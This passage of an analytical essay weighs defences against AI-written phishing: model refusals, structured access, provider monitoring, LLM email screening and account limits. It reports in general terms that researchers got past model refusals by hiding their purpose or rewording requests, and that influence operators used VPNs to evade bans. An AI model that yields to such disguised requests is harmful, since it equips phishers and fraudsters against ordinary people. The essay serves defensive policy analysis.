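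However, their findings on emails partly support Hazell. They report that AI has changed criminal practice mainly in the writing of approach emails and social frauds, and in the running of automated social media accounts. They also note that the police, security staff and the public report AI use in scams, with clear improvements in writing and translation. According to the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, criminals had most success using AI to run social media bots and to hide patterns that defenders look for.

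None of this shows that criminals now send tailored emails to large numbers of ordinary people. A scammer who asks a chatbot to correct a generic message has adopted AI without changing who gets attacked. To test the prediction, researchers would need to track the share of phishing that is personalised and the kinds of people who receive it. If Hazell is right, spear phishing should make up a growing share of phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1% by Barracuda Networks, another security company.

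The forum study by Hughes and colleagues also has limits. It deliberately concentrated on the criminal underground and left out organised crime groups and governments, which have more money and staff to build a system like the ones in the trials. People with a profitable method may also prefer not to discuss it on a forum.

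## Safeguards, controlled access and automated defence

The models Hazell tested refused openly harmful requests but helped once he hid his purpose. This way, he also got GPT-4 to write a basic piece of malware for the compromise stage. He doesn't claim that it could write sophisticated malware, and he notes that most of the malicious code criminals had got from ChatGPT by then was rudimentary and probably no better than publicly known malware. He doesn't report running GPT-4's code or checking whether ordinary antivirus software would have stopped it.

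Hazell concludes that safeguards built into the model are "likely to be ineffective". He would rather control access to models and use LLMs to screen incoming email.

### Why refusals are a blunt tool

Hazell objects to relying on refusals because users can get round them and because a model may be unable to tell a phishing email from a marketing email. Both are friendly, mention something about the reader and ask for a click. They differ in what the sender plans to do next, which the model cannot observe. Filtering the training data has the same problem, because nobody knows which documents to remove to stop a model from writing phishing emails while keeping it able to write good business emails.

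These objections apply to different safeguards. A safeguard that users easily evade barely hinders honest users, but it achieves little. One strict enough to block every persuasive email with a link would stop many phishers, but also charities and recruiters.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They judge a measure by multiplying two ratios:

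- **Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness Ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a measure is worth having if the result is above 1. (Their prose defines targetedness the other way up, with the loss to legitimate use on top, but only the formula fits their view that a high ratio is good.)

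As an invented example, suppose people use a model to write 10,000 emails, 100 of them for phishing, and each phishing email does 20 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is (100 ÷ 9,900) × 20, or about 0.2. A filter that blocks 60% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 6, so the product is 1.2 and the filter is worth having. If it blocks 30% of the legitimate emails instead, the product falls to 0.4. If half of the blocked criminals try again and succeed, while honest users give up, the first filter's product falls to 0.6.

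Anderljung and Hazell don't estimate these quantities for phishing and list such estimates as future research. Hazell's view that model-level measures strike a poor balance is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one.

### Whether refusals still fail

Hazell's evidence comes from a few models in the spring of 2023, and he doesn't say how many attempts he needed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, a later study by Heiding and colleagues, most of the models refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but small changes to the request got past most of the refusals. The models never refused to research the targets. The researchers suggest that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a web browser.

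These tests, from 2024, show that more than a year of further safety work had not solved the problem, but they do not measure how often current models refuse. A stronger model may be better at noticing signs of deception, such as a false identity, but it still cannot tell what the sender of an ordinary-looking email intends.

Hazell's conclusion is therefore more convincing for single requests than for whole campaigns. A request for one letter from a constituent to an MP looks innocent, but an account that requests 600 of them, each to a different MP, looks very odd. Anderljung and Hazell similarly suggest that filters could be more precise if they considered a user's behaviour across many outputs. That requires someone to watch the account, which is the purpose of Hazell's first proposal.

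### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way to let people use an AI system without giving them a copy of it. The model stays on the provider's computers, and users send requests through a website or programming interface. The provider can monitor use, limit the number of requests, ban people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed people to extract keywords from a text and forbade spam, and the company decided case by case whether to allow social media posts.

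Hazell also proposes screening requests in layers. A small, cheap model would sort requests by risk, and a more advanced one would examine the suspicious ones and flag users who seem to be breaking the rules. Providers could also help the police by searching their stored outputs for the text of a criminal email and identifying the account that produced it.

Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that a database of outputs raises privacy concerns, takes a lot of computing and sometimes produces false matches. Shevlane thinks that providers can monitor use while protecting privacy, but he leaves open how. Even a small error rate could affect many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to a news report that Heiding and colleagues cite. If screening wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each week, 800,000 people would come under suspicion. A provider could flag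 only the most blatant cases, but would then miss more criminals.

Tracing is harder than Hazell's brief description suggests. The police have to work out which provider's model wrote the email, and the criminal may have edited the text or opened the account under a false name.

Shevlane also considers the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He argues that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it.

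### What OpenAI does in 2026

OpenAI now does much of what Hazell proposed. It has published reports on misuse of its models for two and a half years, according to its October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. That report describes two covert attempts to sway public opinion, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI banned the accounts involved and shared information on both cases with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

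The Russian case shows why it helps to look at more than single outputs. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign material. A filter for propaganda alone could easily have missed them. The operators also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get round OpenAI's block on users in Russia, so blocks and bans will not keep out every determined user.

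OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another case, in which investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation that included a website full of copied academic work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reports bans on two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.

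The closest case to phishing is a scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations.

These cases are good evidence that monitoring can find organised groups, but much weaker evidence that it prevents crime, because the number of groups OpenAI missed is unknown and a banned user can switch to another service.

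### Models that no provider can monitor

The obvious alternative is an open-weight model. Hazell recognises that providers lose most of their control once people can download a model, and that users can fine-tune it to perform better at harmful tasks. Providers also cannot recall downloaded copies.

Czybik and colleagues have since shown that this is practical by generating personalised emails with local models, which no provider could monitor. They had earlier used GPT-4o, a commercial model, to write the fictitious examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI might have noticed that step, but it could not have seen the campaign itself.

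Hazell argues that structured access remains useful as long as the best closed models are clearly ahead of the open ones. That is a good argument for crimes that need the most capable models. For phishing, it matters more whether open models are good enough, and in Braunschweig even small ones wrote personalised emails that did better than generic ones. Open models have improved since then, so even a large gap would not keep criminals from sending tailored emails. The gap might still limit the quality of those emails, and structured access could deter people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves.

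In May 2023, Hazell wrote that it was not yet clear whether open models could do enough harm to justify banning them, and called for careful monitoring. In the December version, he wrote that regulation should not necessarily be rushed. This caution seems right for phishing, because criminals could still use the models that were good enough in Braunschweig even if new releases were banned.

### Screening incoming email

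Hazell's other proposal is to have an LLM screen incoming email, which works whichever model the attacker uses. The LLM would read each email, look for deceptive web addresses and compare the message with earlier ones from the same contact. Unlike the recipient, it would never be tired or in a hurry. Automated filters have a good record against ordinary spam. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

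They also point out that the system doesn't need to detect whether an AI wrote the email. This is an advantage because an OpenAI tool from 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

Heiding and colleagues tested the idea on 381 emails. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of each email, and had each model rate how suspicious the email was from 0 to 100. They counted a score of 50 or more as a warning.

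| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails sent to participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI emails written for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Conventional phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude detected 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%), and the ten it missed were all conventional. GPT-4o missed most of the AI-generated emails, so detection depends heavily on the choice of model.

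Claude's result is less general than it looks. The researchers produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails with the same set of instructions, so the test mostly measures how well Claude recognises one style. Claude also often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, a clue that would be missing if the email came from a colleague's hijacked account.

In a smaller test on 20 emails, models detected more phishing when the researchers asked them directly whether an email was suspicious. According to the paper's introduction, this did not produce more false positives (legitimate emails wrongly flagged as phishing), but the results section reports many from Mistral's model.

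### Why 18 legitimate emails are too few

Claude had no false positives, but it was tested on only 18 legitimate emails. If it normally flagged 5% of legitimate mail, it would have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 18. The table below shows what different error rates would mean for an organisation that receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing, roughly the share Heiding and colleagues give for email in general. In every row, the filter catches 97 of the 100 phishing emails.

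| True false positive rate | Chance of no errors on 18 emails | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 83% | 99 | 49% |
| 5% | 40% | 495 | 16% |
| 15% | 5% | 1,485 | 6% |

Claude's perfect score leaves open whether it would be a very useful filter or one whose warnings are mostly wrong. Legitimate emails are so much more common than phishing emails that even a low error rate on them produces many false alarms, and people who get too many will start to ignore them. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed to test about 3,000 legitimate emails with no errors. They accept that their sample cannot support claims about email filtering in general.

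### What screening would cost

Heiding and colleagues report that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They calculate that Claude Opus would pay for itself if at least 1.12% of emails were phishing, even at their lowest conversion rate of 0.6%. However, they appear to assume that everyone who receives a phishing email clicks. With the 54% click rate from their own trial, the threshold rises to about 2.1%, twice the actual share of phishing. With the same click rate and their middle conversion rate of 2.35%, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, and screening would pay for itself.

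They also combine the prices of newer models with detection rates from 2024, and leave out the cost of false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails and each one took a minute to sort out, the lost time would cost about $5.70 per 1,000 emails at the average US wage, which is more than the bill for GPT-5.

Existing filters could be much better. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. This was presumably in a separate check, since the emails in the trial itself bypassed the filter. In the smaller trial, ordinary filters blocked none of the AI emails, although they had stopped several old phishing emails in pilot tests. Neither result shows how an LLM filter would perform in a real inbox.

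Czybik and colleagues add that the sender names in their campaign would have been a reliable warning sign. Each recipient saw only one plausible message, but the university's mail system received thousands of emails from the same small set of invented people. As with the requests for letters to MPs, the campaign as a whole is easier to recognise than any single message.

### Limiting the damage after a click

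Both of Hazell's proposals are meant to stop an attack before anyone falls for it. He says little about what an organisation should do after someone does. This is a serious omission, given how many people clicked in both trials.

Czybik and colleagues put technical limits first. These measures do not depend on recognising a phishing email or knowing who wrote it. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone does not open the account. Some criminals trick people into handing over the code too, which is one reason to limit what each account can reach. If staff can open only the systems they need, and the organisation divides its network into separate parts, an intruder with one login cannot go far. Opening risky attachments in an isolated environment similarly limits what malware can reach.

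The case for training is weaker. Czybik and colleagues cite some studies that found training effective and others that found little benefit. Heiding and colleagues doubt that it will be enough against AI-written attacks. In Braunschweig, people clicked even though the advance notice included training material.

Removing personal information from the web has limits too. Universities and public bodies need to publish the names and roles of many staff, and MPs cannot realistically hide theirs. Shortening a long public profile may not help much, since the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click. Removing all personal information, however, would have ruled out personalised emails in Braunschweig.

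Technical limits on accounts also do not stop an employee from paying a false invoice that they believe is real. The best protection against this is to confirm the request through another channel, such as by calling a number already on file. The language models that Heiding and colleagues tested gave similar advice when asked how to answer a suspicious email.
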